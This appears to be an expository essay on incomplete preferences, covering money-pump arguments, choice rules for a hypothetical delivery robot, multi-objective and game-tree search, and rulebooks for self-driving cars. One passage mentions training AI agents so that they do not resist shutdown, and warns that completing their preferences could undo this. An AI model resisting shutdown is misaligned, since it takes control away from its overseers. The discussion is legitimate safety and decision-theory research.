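*Share the Sugar* (Tarsney, Lederman and Spears, 2024) argues for that conclusion about the value of lives. Suppose an artist's life and a banker's life are incomparable, and remain so if the artist's pay rises slightly. A coin flip will decide what happens to two people, Kim and Lee.

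| | Lottery 1, heads | Lottery 1, tails | Lottery 2, heads | Lottery 2, tails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kim | Artist | Banker | Better-paid artist | Banker |
| Lee | Banker | Artist | Artist | Banker |

Kim's chances are better in Lottery 2 and Lee's are the same in both, so Lottery 2 seems better overall. But if the two lives are incomparable, each possible outcome of Lottery 2 is incomparable with each possible outcome of Lottery 1. In Lottery 1 one person becomes an artist and the other a banker, while in Lottery 2 both have the same career, and there is no basis for ranking these combinations. By Negative Dominance, Lottery 2 is then not better. If we keep both principles, we have to deny that the lives are incomparable.

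Francis and Gustafsson reply that Negative Dominance is false. Suppose someone can choose either a job with a salary of $160,000 and 35 days of holiday, or a coin toss between a job with $100,000 and 55 days and a job with $200,000 and 5 days. They might not prefer the first job to either of the others, but still prefer it to the toss, which averages only $150,000 and 30 days. Francis and Gustafsson say Negative Dominance has an "overall-ranking fetish", because it depends only on how the outcomes rank, and not on the money and holidays that are the person's reasons for ranking them.

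Tarsney and colleagues concede that giving up Negative Dominance is the most natural response for someone committed to incomparability. They suggest a weaker principle that may explain the appeal of Negative Dominance. Under this principle, one gamble is better than another only if, on every acceptable way of completing the ranking, some outcome of the first is better than some outcome of the second, though the outcomes may differ between completions. For the robot, suppose the acceptable completions are weighted sums of care and speed. A beats B only if care has a high weight, and C beats B only if care has a low one. B therefore beats at least one of A and C on every completion, so the weaker principle allows B to be better than the toss. This reply particularly suits Broome's view that incomparability is vagueness. On that view, it can be certain that B beats one of the two plans but vague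 which one.

They also describe a case without incomparability in which their two main principles conflict. Groups of 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on people come into existence until a random process stops, with no upper limit on the number of groups. The last group has bad lives and everyone before it has good ones. The process gives each person who exists a two-thirds chance of a good life, but the bad lives always outnumber the good ones by one. Swapping the good and bad lives makes everyone's chances worse, yet the good lives are then certain to outnumber the bad. So at least one of the principles has exceptions even if every pair of outcomes is ranked. This makes it less surprising that incomparability produces exceptions too.

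For the delivery robot, giving up Negative Dominance seems to do little harm. It lets the robot prefer B to the toss, as an owner who cares about average care and speed would want. But Bales and colleagues can't make this move. If the robot may take any box whose contents are never worse than the other's, it may also toss the coin between A and C when B is available, because neither A nor C is worse than B.

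## Making a series of choices without a complete ranking

Suppose the delivery robot has chosen A+, which is plan A with the bus-lane permit, at (9, 3). A dispatcher offers to swap A+ for B, at (6, 6). Neither plan dominates the other, so the robot may accept. The dispatcher then offers to swap B for A, at (9, 2). Again, neither plan dominates the other, so the robot may accept. It has now given the permit to the dispatcher and has a plan that is as gentle as A+ but slower.

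Philosophers call this a money pump because the victim usually pays in money. *Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson, 2022) opens with a job candidate in 1955 who prefers a full professorship at $5,000 to an associate professorship at $5,500, the associate professorship to an assistant professorship at $6,000, and the assistant professorship to the full one. A dean repeatedly offers to swap the candidate's current contract for the one the candidate prefers to it, and charges $20 each time. After three swaps, the candidate has the first contract again and is $60 poorer.

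The candidate's preferences force the loss because the candidate wants every one of those changes, whereas the robot's preferences only permit its loss. If the robot tosses a coin over each offer, it keeps A+ half the time, ends with B a quarter of the time and ends with A a quarter of the time. It could also lose much more, because the second offer could have been a plan at (7, 0), which is incomparable with B but much worse than A+.

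The pump works on a robot that decides on the first offer without considering what will follow, and on the second without remembering A+. Gustafsson doesn't count a loss as a sign of irrational preferences if the victim simply knew less than the exploiter. For a loss to count, the agent must know every offer in advance and keep the same preferences throughout.

Writers on AI safety have often made a stronger claim, citing "coherence theorems" that supposedly prove an agent will sometimes choose a dominated course of action unless it maximizes expected utility. The philosopher Elliott Thornley argued in 2023 that no such theorem exists. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem starts from axioms and isn't about dominated courses of action. Another cited theorem is, but it assumes complete preferences. Money-pump arguments do connect the axioms to dominated courses of action, but only with extra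 premises about how the agent chooses. Completeness is itself one of the axioms, and Gustafsson's arguments for the other three (transitivity, independence and continuity) all assume it.

### Refusing every swap that is not an improvement

The robot could treat its current plan as the default and accept a swap only if the new plan ranks above it. In *Why Subagents?*, John Wentworth (2019) describes an agent like this as a committee in which every member has a veto. In his example, one member wants pepperoni and the other wants mushrooms. They will swap a pizza with one topping for a pizza with both, but they never swap pepperoni for mushroom or the reverse. The robot's ranking has dimension 2, so its committee needs two members, one for care and one for speed.

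When the dispatcher offers B for A+, the care member vetoes the swap because the care score would fall from 9 to 6, so the robot keeps A+. The robot needs no foresight and only has to remember its current plan. Every swap it accepts is an improvement, so by transitivity it can never end with a worse plan than it started with.

Wentworth interprets a gap in the ranking as a preference for staying put, so where the robot ends up depends on where it started. According to Wentworth, financial markets behave similarly. Traders never spontaneously redistribute wealth among themselves, so what the market does next depends partly on who has already become rich.

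The committee does worse if the dispatcher reverses the offers. The robot now starts with A, can swap it for B, and can then swap B for A+. The care member vetoes the first swap, so the robot keeps A. It is no worse off than when it started, but the two swaps would certainly have brought it a better plan.

### Remembering what it has turned down

Thornley suggests a different rule, which is never to choose an option worse than one already turned down. A robot following this rule may swap A+ for B, but must then refuse to swap B for A, because A is worse than the A+ it gave up, so it ends with either A+ or B.

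If the robot knows the offers in advance and can predict its own choices, the rule never makes it act against its preferences. Suppose it did, after the robot had given up A+ and had to choose between X and Y. The rule would forbid X because X is worse than A+, leaving the robot with Y, which is worse than X. By transitivity, Y is also worse than A+. Giving up A+ could therefore only lead to something worse, and a robot that knew this would have kept A+.

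Without foresight, the robot can reach a point where the rule forbids every remaining option. Suppose it swaps A+ for B, and then a road closure rules out B and leaves only A and a plan at (9, 1). Both are worse than A+, so the rule forbids both, though the robot should obviously take A. Thornley would blame the loss on what the robot didn't know rather than on the gaps in its ranking.

The rule also depends only on past choices, so it doesn't secure the gain when the offers come in the reverse order. A robot that starts with A and refuses B has never turned down A+, because nobody has offered it yet. Thornley later proposed a more general rule called Caprice, under which the robot rules out any sequence of swaps if another available sequence leads to a better result, and picks freely from the rest.

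### Choosing among whole strategies

A strategy specifies how an agent will answer every offer it might receive. In *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, Petersen (2023) proves that an agent with incomplete preferences can avoid both sure losses and missed sure gains by choosing among strategies. At each step, the agent first discards every strategy that is worse than another it can still follow, and any strategy it finds exactly as good as a discarded one. It then discards any remaining strategy that is worse than an acceptable one that was available earlier. It may follow any strategy that is left.

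In the original sequence, the robot can keep A+, swap once and get B, or swap twice and get A. Swapping twice is worse than keeping A+, so the robot ends with A+ or B. If it swaps once, the second part of the rule stops it from swapping B for A. In the reversed sequence, the robot can keep A, swap once and get B, or swap twice and get A+. It rules out keeping A, so it must make at least the first swap.

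The result requires the agent's preferences to satisfy Suzumura's condition on cycles. The agent must also know which choices it may face and attach precise probabilities to chance events. If nothing is left to chance, it can either plan afresh at every step or work backwards from the last choice. With chance events, planning afresh works only if the probability of an event doesn't depend on what the agent plans to do afterwards. Working backwards doesn't need that restriction. An agent that sticks to its original strategy is safe by construction.

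The table shows which plans each rule allows the robot to end with.

| Rule | A+, then B, then A | A, then B, then A+ | What the robot must remember |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept any swap that isn't for the worse | A+, B or A | A, B or A+ | Its current plan |
| Accept only improvements | A+ | A | Its current plan |
| Never go below something already turned down | A+ or B | A, B or A+ | The plans it has turned down |
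| Choose among whole strategies | A+ or B | B or A+ | Its strategy, or the plans it has turned down |

### Would the committee bargain its vetoes away?

Wentworth changed his mind about committees because of the missed gain. In 2023 he and David Lorell argued that members who can make binding agreements will trade their vetoes and so complete the committee's ranking.

Suppose that on 60 mornings out of 100 the robot starts with A and can swap it for B, and on the other 40 it starts with B and can swap it for A+. The vetoes block every swap, so the robot carries out A 60 times and B 40 times. Before the first morning, the speed member offers to stop vetoing swaps from B to A+. In return, the care member agrees to a random draw that gives it a two-thirds chance of losing its veto on swaps from A to B. On average, the robot then carries out A+ 40 times, B 40 times and A 20 times, so B is as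 common as before and A+ replaces 40 of the 60 uses of A. Average care stays at 7.8 and average speed rises from 3.6 to 4.

The agreement ranks A+ above B and, depending on the draw, may also rank B above A. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that the members will keep bargaining until a single number per plan can describe the committee's choices. They concede that this may fail if the members disagree about which offers are likely.

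Thornley and Petersen reply that the argument depends on a shortsighted rule, under which the committee considers only the current swap and keeps its plan unless the swap is an improvement. A robot that chose a strategy for all 100 mornings would never choose to refuse every swap, because it could do better on average. It could make the same swaps without first deciding that B is better than A.

Wentworth answered that an agent can look ahead without knowing which offers will come. Thornley responded by treating the uncertain future as a gamble. Suppose the robot has A and can swap it for B, and there is then an even chance that the dispatcher will offer A+ for B. If the robot plans to accept A+ whenever it can, the swap averages 7.5 for care and 4.5 for speed. On average, the swap is less gentle than A but faster, so the robot may make it or refuse it. If the robot refuses, it will sometimes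 miss A+, but it hasn't turned down a gamble that was better than keeping A.

Thornley argues that if the robot doesn't foresee the second offer, it never learns that it missed anything and so has no reason to change its preferences. It is like someone who didn't buy a lottery ticket that would have won.

However, someone else might see the missed gain. Wentworth and Lorell suggest that a designer or a training process could shape a shortsighted agent's preferences in advance. Thornley accepts that this could fill the gaps in those preferences, but points out that a designer can also decide to leave them. Filling them doesn't always help. Suppose a shortsighted robot chooses between A and B every morning. On half the mornings, choosing A leads to A and choosing B leads to A+. On the other half, choosing A leads to B+, at (6, 7), and choosing B leads to B. Always choosing A misses an improvement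 half the time, and so does always choosing B or tossing a coin. All three approaches average 7.5 for care and 4.5 for speed.

So shortsighted agents can be under pressure to complete their preferences, but only if some offers are more common than others and the agents are shaped by something that takes more of the future into account than they do. Many AI systems may fit that description, since training shapes them. *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley 2025) proposes training AI agents to have preferences only between courses of events of the same length, so that they don't resist being shut down. If training also gave them preferences between courses of different lengths, it would remove the feature meant to keep them safe.

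### Four offers and a sunk cost

Gustafsson defends completeness using Decision-Tree Separability, the premise that whether a choice is rational depends only on what the agent can still reach. Once the robot has swapped A+ for B, it can no longer get A+, so taking A instead of B is not irrational. Thornley's and Petersen's rules both violate this premise if they are meant as requirements of rationality, because they forbid A based on a plan that is no longer available.

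In Gustafsson's view, the robot's mistake was accepting the first swap. It gave up A+ for a position from which it might rationally end up with A, which is worse, and couldn't reach anything better than A+. A cautious robot therefore refuses the first swap and keeps A+. This avoids the two-offer pump, but Gustafsson has a longer one that exploits this caution. The robot starts with A+ and receives up to four offers, which stop if it accepts one.

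1. Swap A+ for A, at (9, 2).
2. Swap A+ for a plan at (9, 1).
3. Swap A+ for B, at (6, 6).
4. Swap A+ for a slower version of B, at (6, 5).

The robot works backwards from the fourth offer, where A+ and the slower version of B are incomparable, so it might choose either. At the third offer, refusing B might leave it with the slower version of B and couldn't lead to anything better than B, so a cautious robot takes B. At the second, it therefore faces a choice between (9, 1) and B, which are incomparable, and it might choose either. At the first, refusing A might leave it with (9, 1), which is worse than A, and couldn't lead to anything better than A, so it accepts A. This time, caution has forced it to give up a point of speed that it could have kept by refusing all four offers.

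Oddly, a shortsighted robot avoids this loss. It refuses the first offer because A is worse than A+, and the second for the same reason. After that it may end with A+, B or the slower version of B, none of which is worse than A+. The cautious robot loses because it doesn't assume it will choose well at the fourth offer.

A robot that follows through on a strategy can decide at the start to refuse every offer, predict that it will do so, and keep A+. This doesn't require it to choose against its preferences, since it doesn't prefer the slower version of B. By contrast, to escape a pump designed for someone with foresight, the job candidate would at some point have to stick to a contract while preferring another. Gustafsson agrees that the argument for completeness fails if rationality requires an agent to follow its plan whenever it doesn't prefer to deviate, but sees nothing irrational in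 deviating. The robot ruled out the slower version of B because B itself was available, and by the fourth offer B is no longer available.

Gustafsson may be right about what a reasonable person could do at the fourth offer, but this is less of a worry for someone building a robot, who needs to know what the robot will do and can program it to keep to its strategy. Gustafsson's argument concerns what rationality requires in any possible situation, so it doesn't assume that anyone is likely to meet these offers. It is a serious argument for completeness if one accepts Decision-Tree Separability, but for anyone else the four offers are mainly a reason to give the robot a memory.

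### Does the robot end up with a total order anyway?

In discussion with Petersen, Wentworth objected that choosing a strategy just moves the problem to the start. The agent picks one of several acceptable strategies and from then on behaves as though it had complete preferences. If it picks B over A+ and then refuses every other offer, it looks just like an agent that ranks B first.

Petersen replies that this confuses what the agent chose with what it was allowed to choose. Once a mule that can't compare hay with water sets off towards the water, we can predict where it will end up, but not what it will do the next time someone puts out hay and water. Similarly, a robot that picks B from a list of A, A+ and B may pick A+ from the same list next time.

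A series of swaps can also provide evidence. Suppose the robot swaps A for B, swaps B back for A, and then refuses to swap A for B+. By the small-improvement test, A and B are not tied, so fixed scores applied to each swap can't explain all three choices. But a scalar maximizer that gave A the highest score and cared only about where it finished could have made the same choices. To tell the two apart, the dispatcher could make each swap final with some small probability. The maximizer would then never leave A, whereas a robot with gaps in its ranking might still risk ending with B.

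Unexpected choices can make the robot act as if it had ranked two plans that it considers incomparable. Suppose it chooses B over A+, expecting no further choices, and the dispatcher then offers A. If the robot applies Petersen's rule to everything it has been offered, it must refuse A, although it could have chosen A if it had started with only A and B. Petersen shows that an unexpected choice doesn't reduce the robot's freedom if it adds no new options. Petersen also shows that if it does add new options, the robot can still choose any of the plans that are incomparable with each other and not worse than any other option, provided that its preferences are transitive and the only surprises are further choices.

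Petersen also gives a stronger guarantee for options that fall into separate groups, where the agent can compare any two options in the same group but never two from different groups. The agent can then still choose the best option in any group, however many choices it faces. The delivery robot's plans don't form such groups. A plan at (9, 6) is better than both A and B, so it would have to be in the same group as each of them, but A and B are incomparable and so can't share a group. The robot keeps some of its freedom, but we can't use this guarantee to work out how much.

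### What the robot has to remember

A robot that adds care and speed doesn't need a record of past offers to avoid the original pump. A+ and B both total 12, so it may make the first swap, but A totals 11, so it refuses the second. If it never accepts a lower total, it can't end with a lower one than it started with. It still needs foresight to secure every gain, because a good plan may be reachable only by accepting a worse one first.

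A robot with gaps in its ranking can also manage without a record if it accepts only improvements, but it will then miss gains. To do better, it has to remember its strategy or some of the plans it has turned down. If it keeps a list of rejected plans, it can leave out A once A+ is on it, because anything worse than A is also worse than A+. The list therefore never needs to contain two plans that the robot can rank against each other. If both scores are whole numbers from 0 to 10, the list never needs more than 11 entries. With a third score on the same scale, it may need as many as 91. The robot can clear the list once it has delivered the parcel, because the plans it rejected for that parcel don't matter for the next one.

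*Why Subagents?* treats this memory as part of the agent's current state, which can be done whenever an agent's choices depend on its history. "A after giving up A+" and "A when nothing better was on offer" then become two different outcomes, and a scalar could give the first a 0 and the second a 1. Gustafsson objects that it is irrational to care about such a difference for its own sake. The score also saves no memory, because the robot needs to know what it has turned down to calculate it.

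## Searching for plans with values that are only partly ordered

So far the robot has chosen from a finished list of plans. In practice, a planner builds plans step by step and discards most of them before they are complete, because there are too many to finish. Choosing any undominated plan is sensible when the list is finished, but it can go wrong partway through a search.

Suppose the robot compares routes by minutes and jolts, and fewer of each is better. Two routes reach the market square, one with values (1, 4) and the other with (4, 1), and the rest of the trip from the square adds (1, 1). A third route avoids the square and totals (3, 6). The two routes to the square are incomparable, so the robot chooses between them at random and discards the first. This leaves complete routes with totals of (5, 2) and (3, 6), which are also incomparable, so the robot may take the one that avoids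 the square. But the discarded route would have totaled (2, 5), which is better than (3, 6) in both minutes and jolts.

If the robot had added minutes and jolts together, the two routes to the square would have tied at 5, and it could have safely discarded either one. A planner can discard one of two tied partial plans, but it may need to keep both if they are incomparable.

### No single value to pass up the tree

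The problem is worse when something outside the robot's control also affects the result. Game-playing programs deal with opponents by building a tree of moves and replies. They score the positions at the bottom and work upward, taking the highest score among the options on the program's turns and the lowest on the opponent's. Müller (2002) points out in *Multicriteria Evaluation in Computer Game-Playing, and its Relation to AI Planning* that this depends on a property of total orders: the maximum and minimum of a set of numbers always belong to the set. In a partial order, two incomparable values have no maximum or minimum. Müller grants that programs that score positions with weighted sums have been very successful, but argues that such sums compare features that cannot meaningfully be compared.

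A robot can use the same kind of tree to prepare for bad luck. Suppose it must choose between the ring road and the high street. Roadworks will then force it to turn east or west, and after that it may still have a choice of plans. Each plan again has a pair of scores, for care and speed, and higher scores are better.

| Road | Forced turn | Plans still available |
|---|---|---|
| Ring road | East | (9, 2) or (5, 5) |
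| Ring road | West | (3, 8) or (6, 4) |
| High street | East | (6, 6) |
| High street | West | (7, 5) |

If a robot adds care and speed, the best totals in the four rows are 11, 11, 12 and 12. The ring road therefore guarantees 11 and the high street 12, so the robot takes the high street. A robot that keeps care and speed as a pair cannot get past the first row, because neither (9, 2) nor (5, 5) is the maximum.

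It could pass a bound up the tree instead. The join of the first row is (9, 5) and the join of the second is (6, 8). Taking the lower score on each value gives (6, 5) as the worst case for the ring road. The high street also gets (6, 5), so the two roads look equally good. But only the high street guarantees 6 for care and 5 for speed. On the ring road, the robot can guarantee (6, 2), (5, 4) or (3, 5), depending on which plan it would choose after each turn, and all of these are worse. The joins were too high because they combined the care of one plan with the speed of another. In a deeper tree the robot would compute bounds of bounds, and Müller notes that the approximation keeps getting weaker.

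The robot could instead pass all three of those guarantees upward, and it would then correctly prefer the high street on this measure. But it would still discard the strategy of choosing (9, 2) after an east turn and (3, 8) after a west turn, because that strategy guarantees only (3, 2), which (5, 4) dominates. This is the only strategy that always leads to a very gentle delivery or a very fast one, and the owner who ranked both C and A above B might well want it. To keep it, the robot would have to record the whole set of possible results for every strategy and compare these sets. Pallab Dasgupta and colleagues worked out a method of this kind in 1996, but Müller found no sign that anyone used it in practice.

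### How fast the undominated sets grow

Keeping every undominated value can take a great deal of memory even without roadworks. For example, a row of junctions might have two streets between each junction and the next. On the first stretch, one street takes 1 minute and has no jolts, and the other takes no time and has 1 jolt. These amounts double with each stretch, to 2 on the second, 4 on the third, and so on.

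After three stretches there are eight routes, whose minutes and jolts are (0, 7), (1, 6), (2, 5) and so on up to (7, 0). Each pair adds up to 7, so no route dominates another. After 20 stretches there are 1,048,576 undominated routes through only 21 junctions. A planner that added minutes to jolts would need to store only one route to each junction.

Without the doubling, if every street added either 1 minute or 1 jolt, 20 stretches would give only 21 different results. Real maps fall in between. Salzman, Hernández Ulloa and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Objective Search*, say that a large road network can have thousands of undominated routes between two places.

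Some planners keep these sets smaller by merging partial routes with nearly the same costs during the search. *Approximate Multi-Objective Search Under Rulebooks* (2026) applies this idea to driving rules in an algorithm called RA*pex.

### Asking a yes-or-no question

Müller (2000), in *Partial Order Bounding*, avoids passing vectors up the tree at all. The program compares values only at the bottom, in three steps:

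1. Someone lists the minimally acceptable results. Suppose the owner will accept (8, 2) or (3, 7), or anything at least as good as one of them.
2. The robot marks each plan at the bottom of the tree as a success or a failure. Here (9, 2) and (3, 8) are successes and the other four plans are failures.
3. It runs an ordinary two-valued search. Where the robot chooses, one success is enough. Where the roadworks decide, every branch has to succeed.

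The high street fails, but the ring road succeeds because there is an acceptable plan after either turn. The robot lost this strategy when it passed guarantees upward. The ring road needs both entries on the list, because it would fail after a west turn if the owner accepted only (8, 2), and after an east turn if the owner accepted only (3, 7). If the only entry were (5, 5), the high street would succeed and the ring road would fail.

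Müller tried the method on capturing races in Go, in which two groups of stones each try to capture the other first. Müller (1999), in *Problems A-F*, gives the search effort for 12 cases. In one case it was 18, compared with 4,199 for a standard search, but in another it was 20, compared with 33. The new method could also recognise a won race early, while the standard search counted a race as over only when one side had captured the other. When the standard search used the partial order to discard bad moves, its effort fell from 4,199 to 1,066. Much of the further reduction to 18 probably came from recognising wins early.

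As with satisficing, the pass-or-fail result is again a scalar. It doesn't rank one success above another, so if both roads succeed, the robot still has to choose between them. It could apply increasingly strict tests until only one road passes. But then the number of tests a road passes is a score, and whoever wrote the tests has chosen a complete ranking, with ties.

Ginsberg and Jaffray (2002) make a related objection in *Alpha-Beta Pruning Under Partial Orders*. Somebody has to supply the list of acceptable results, and Müller suggests mapping the partial order onto the whole numbers and taking thresholds from there. They accept that this works for capturing races but doubt that it would work for the card game bridge.

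### Why bridge programs wait before using a number

Their doubt comes from a problem that arises even when winning is all that matters. Suppose someone draws a card from a full deck. One move wins if the card is an ace, and another wins if it is a spade. The second move looks better because it has a 1 in 4 chance of winning, while the first has only a 1 in 13 chance. But suppose the player must also win a second game with the same card and the same move. In that game, the first move again wins on an ace, but the second wins on a heart. No card is both a spade and a heart, so the second move can never win both games.

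The chance of winning each game doesn't record which cards win it, and the program needs this information when it combines the games. Ginsberg and Jaffray conclude that a number for each move is truly meaningful only at the root of the tree, where the player has to choose. Thresholds based on probability have the same defect, because two ways of winning may each be less likely than a third but together be more likely than it.

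*The αμ Search Algorithm for the Game of Bridge* (Cazenave and Ventos, 2019) describes a program that keeps this information. The program generates several possible deals of the hidden cards and records a win (1) or a loss (0) for each in a vector. In one example with three possible deals, the opponent can move to either of two positions. In the first, the program can choose between (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 1). In the second, its best option is (1, 0, 0).

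A program that passed only the option with the best average up the search tree would choose (0, 1, 1) in the first position. The opponent is assumed to see all the cards, so the opponent would move to the first position in the first deal and to the second position in the other two, and the program would lose every time. If the program passes both vectors up the tree, it finds that choosing (1, 0, 0) in both positions wins the first deal whatever the opponent does.

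At the root, the program averages each vector and plays the move with the best chance of winning. The final choice therefore uses a scalar, but using one lower in the tree would have given the wrong answer. The practical benefit was small. Over 500 games with 20 imagined deals, the program won 63.0% when it looked two of its own moves ahead, compared with 60.2% for the standard method. With 40 imagined deals, both won 62.4%. The extra search raised the average time per move from about 0.1 seconds to 0.36.

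Programs also save time through alpha-beta pruning, which skips branches that can't affect the result. Ginsberg and Jaffray prove that its simplest form is valid exactly when every two values have a join and a meet (the highest value that is no higher than either). The full form also requires joins and meets to distribute over each other, as multiplication distributes over addition. Pairs of scores for care and speed satisfy both conditions. Their bridge program solved endings with up to 32 cards in a few seconds, while an earlier program, on a slower computer, took an average of 571 seconds to find approximate solutions for 13 cards.

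Pruning doesn't always save time, though. Li, Zanuttini and colleagues (2022) found in *Generalisation of Alpha-Beta Search for AND-OR Graphs With Partially Ordered Values* that when the values were large sets, computing joins and meets sometimes took longer than searching the branches that pruning would have skipped.

### Go positions that cannot be ranked

Positions can be incomparable even when there is no hidden information and only winning matters. Combinatorial game theory, which John Conway, Elwyn Berlekamp and Richard Guy developed, studies games that split into independent parts, where a player chooses one part to move in each turn. One position ranks at least as high as another for a given player if that player would do at least as well with it, no matter who moves first or what other parts are in play.

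Nim is a simple example. Players take turns removing one or more tokens from a single heap, and a player who cannot move loses. If the table is empty, whoever has to move first loses. If there is a single token, whoever moves first takes it and wins. So a player who moves first would rather have the token on the table, and a player who moves second would rather have the table empty. The two positions are incomparable, but not equal, because exchanging one for the other changes who wins.

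Late in a game of Go, the stones often divide the board into regions that no longer affect one another. Müller's *Decomposition Search* uses combinatorial game theory to solve such endgames exactly. The program searches each region separately and allows for one player making several moves in a row there, because the opponent may be playing elsewhere. It then evaluates each local position and compares moves by how much each would improve its region. These improvements are also only partly ordered. In Go, one move's improvement usually dominates the others, and that move is optimal. If none does, the program must combine the values of the regions, which can be slow.

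The method found a 62-move solution to one endgame in 1.1 seconds on a late-1990s computer. Alpha-beta search of the whole board is already impractical with about 15 moves left. In the worst case, the time for a whole-board search grows exponentially with the size of the whole problem, while the time for the local searches grows exponentially only with the size of the largest region.

This is strong evidence that a practical search can work without giving every position a number. The partly ordered values record how much moving first in a region matters, which a single number would leave out, and they make the search much faster. However, the method needs a board that splits into regions, and the players can still rank every possible outcome of the whole game.

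### Choosing what to explore next

A planner must also choose which unfinished plan to extend next. A*, a standard shortest-route method, adds the length of each unfinished route to an optimistic estimate of the distance left, and extends the route with the lowest sum. In multi-objective A*, the sums are vectors, and several may be undominated. Most versions choose among these lexicographically, for example by least time, with ties broken by fewest jolts.

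This is a total order, but it needn't affect which plans the robot ends up with. Skyler, Shperberg and colleagues prove in *Theoretical Study on Multi-objective Heuristic Search* that, under standard assumptions about the estimates and ties, the choice of total order changes only the sequence in which the program extends unfinished routes, not which routes it extends.

The order in which the search considers routes matters if the robot has to stop early. Skyler and colleagues ran 200 searches on a road map. With two costs, lexicographic order produced its first complete route after about 17% of the work, while ordering by the average cost took 47%. But in every search, lexicographic order produced the full set of undominated routes only at the very end. Ordering first by the smaller of each route's costs produced the full set after 43% of the work in one search. A robot that carried out the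 first complete route found under lexicographic order would be ranking its plans lexicographically.

Lexicographic order is popular mainly because it makes dominance quick to check. Routes reach each junction in order of time, so a new route is never faster than an earlier one. If time and jolts are the only criteria, the program just stores the fewest jolts so far at that junction and drops any new route that doesn't have fewer. With more criteria, it can leave time out of every comparison. *Bridging Multi-Valued Heuristics and Dimensionality Reduction in Multi-Objective Search*, a 2026 paper, reports that programs without this shortcut were significantly slower.

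Exact searches can still take a long time. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Asynchronous Parallel Search for Exact Multi-Objective Shortest Paths with Versioned Frontier Snapshots*, divide the work among parallel processes and report searches up to 46.9 times as fast as the best sequential program they tested. On a network of 180 points with 20 objectives, the sequential programs failed to finish many searches within an hour. In the parallel version, one process maintains the list of undominated routes to each junction, and others check new routes against copies that may be slightly out of date. This is safe because dominance is transitive. If a route on the old list dominates a new route, any route that has since replaced the old one also dominates the new one.

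Monte Carlo tree search, which many game programs use, runs many roll-outs and averages the results for each move. It explores the move with the highest average, after adding a bonus for moves it has tried less often. When the results are vectors, the program can explore an undominated move at random, or it can compute a scalar just for choosing what to explore. One such scalar is the area a plan would add to a plot of care against speed, where everything that the plans found so far match or beat is shaded. A and C together cover 36 squares. B would add 12 squares, and plan E, at (7, 4), would add 8. Once the search has found B, E would add only 2, so a plan's score can change as the search finds more plans.

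Averaging vectors can also make the search miss good plans. If half the roll-outs after some move end in A and half end in C, the program may neglect the move because B dominates the average of A and C, even though B dominates neither A nor C. With scalars, the search gradually concentrates on the best continuation and the average rises towards its score, but with vectors there may be no best continuation. The program could store every undominated result for each move, but then the sets can grow as they did on the row of junctions.

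Evolutionary methods keep a population of plans and repeatedly combine and alter the better ones. NSGA-II, which Kalyanmoy Deb and colleagues published in 2002, gives rank 1 to the undominated plans, sets them aside, gives rank 2 to the plans that are now undominated, and so on. Within a rank, it favours plans that differ most from their neighbours, to keep the population varied. Of the robot's five plans, A, B, C and E get rank 1 and D gets rank 2. Within rank 1, A and C come first because they are the extremes. B comes next, then E, because E's neighbours are slightly closer to it than B's are to B.

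This is a complete ranking with ties, but the program uses it only to decide which plans to keep and develop. At the end it returns all the undominated plans it has found, and somebody else chooses among them. The ranks become less useful as the number of values grows. If the values are independent, the chance that one of two random plans dominates the other is 1 in 2 with two values, but only about 1 in 524,000 with twenty. A population of 200 random plans would then most likely all get rank 1, so only the preference for variety would guide the search.

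## Rulebooks for self-driving cars

A self-driving car can't always obey every rule. If a broken-down truck blocks its lane, the car has to cross a lane marking or stay where it is. In *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (2019), Censi, Slutsky and colleagues at the self-driving car company nuTonomy proposed a way to rank a car's options without combining all the rules into one score.

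A rulebook is a set of rules ranked by importance, though some pairs may be left unranked. Each rule gives every trajectory a number for how badly the trajectory violates it, with 0 meaning full compliance. A trajectory here includes the movements of everyone on the road as well as the car's own. The rules can also be goals, such as a short journey or a comfortable ride.

The numbers matter most when the car has to break a rule. If a speed-limit rule scored only 0 or 1, a car that had already exceeded the limit would get the same score whether or not it slowed down. Censi and colleagues therefore suggest scoring the time spent above the limit. For collisions with people, they suggest the kinetic energy transferred to human bodies, so that braking can improve the score even when the car can't avoid a collision.

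### When one trajectory beats another

Write $r(x)$ for how badly trajectory $x$ violates rule $r$. Then $x$ is at least as good as $y$ if it is worse only on rules for which it makes up on a more important one:

$$x \succsim y \iff \text{for every } r \text{ with } r(x) > r(y), \text{ some } r' \text{ ranked above } r \text{ has } r'(x) < r'(y).$$

If $x$ is at least as good as $y$ but $y$ is not at least as good as $x$, then $x$ beats $y$.

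Suppose a self-driving van has to get past a cyclist. Avoiding collisions ranks above both travel time and energy use, but the owner hasn't ranked those two against each other. Lower scores are better.

| Trajectory | Collision | Travel time | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gentle | 0 | 60 | 30 |
| Brisk | 0 | 45 | 40 |
| Jerky | 0 | 65 | 45 |
| Reckless | 2 | 40 | 25 |

The reckless trajectory is the fastest and uses the least energy, so the plain dominance rule would leave it undominated. Under the rulebook, the other three beat it because they are better on the most important rule. The gentle and brisk trajectories both beat the jerky one. Neither beats the other, because one saves energy and the other saves time, so the van has two undominated trajectories.

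The test can't produce a cycle. Suppose $x$ is at least as good as $y$, $y$ is at least as good as $z$, and $x$ is worse than $z$ on some rule. From that rule and those ranked above it, choose a highest-ranked rule on which the three trajectories don't all have the same score. They tie on every rule above the chosen one, so no higher rule can make up for a loss on it. Therefore, on the chosen rule, $x$ is no worse than $y$ and $y$ is no worse than $z$. Since the three scores aren't all equal, $x$ is better than $z$ on that rule. This makes up for the rule on which $x$ is worse, so $x$ is at least as good as $z$.

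### Ranking the rules that are left

According to Censi and colleagues, developers of the nuTonomy cars first resolved the ambiguities in the rulebook "until a total order is obtained", and the planner then searched for the trajectory that best respected it. With all the rules in a total order, the rulebook ranks trajectories lexicographically, so the cars didn't have to choose among incomparable trajectories.

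In one example, a car meets an obstacle. Getting past it is the most important rule, and taking a short path is the least important. Keeping to the lane and leaving enough space around the obstacle fall in between and are not ranked against each other. One trajectory stays in the lane but passes close to the obstacle, while another crosses the lane marking to leave more space. These trajectories are incomparable until a developer ranks the two middle rules. The car then stays in the lane if lane keeping ranks higher, or crosses the marking if clearance does.

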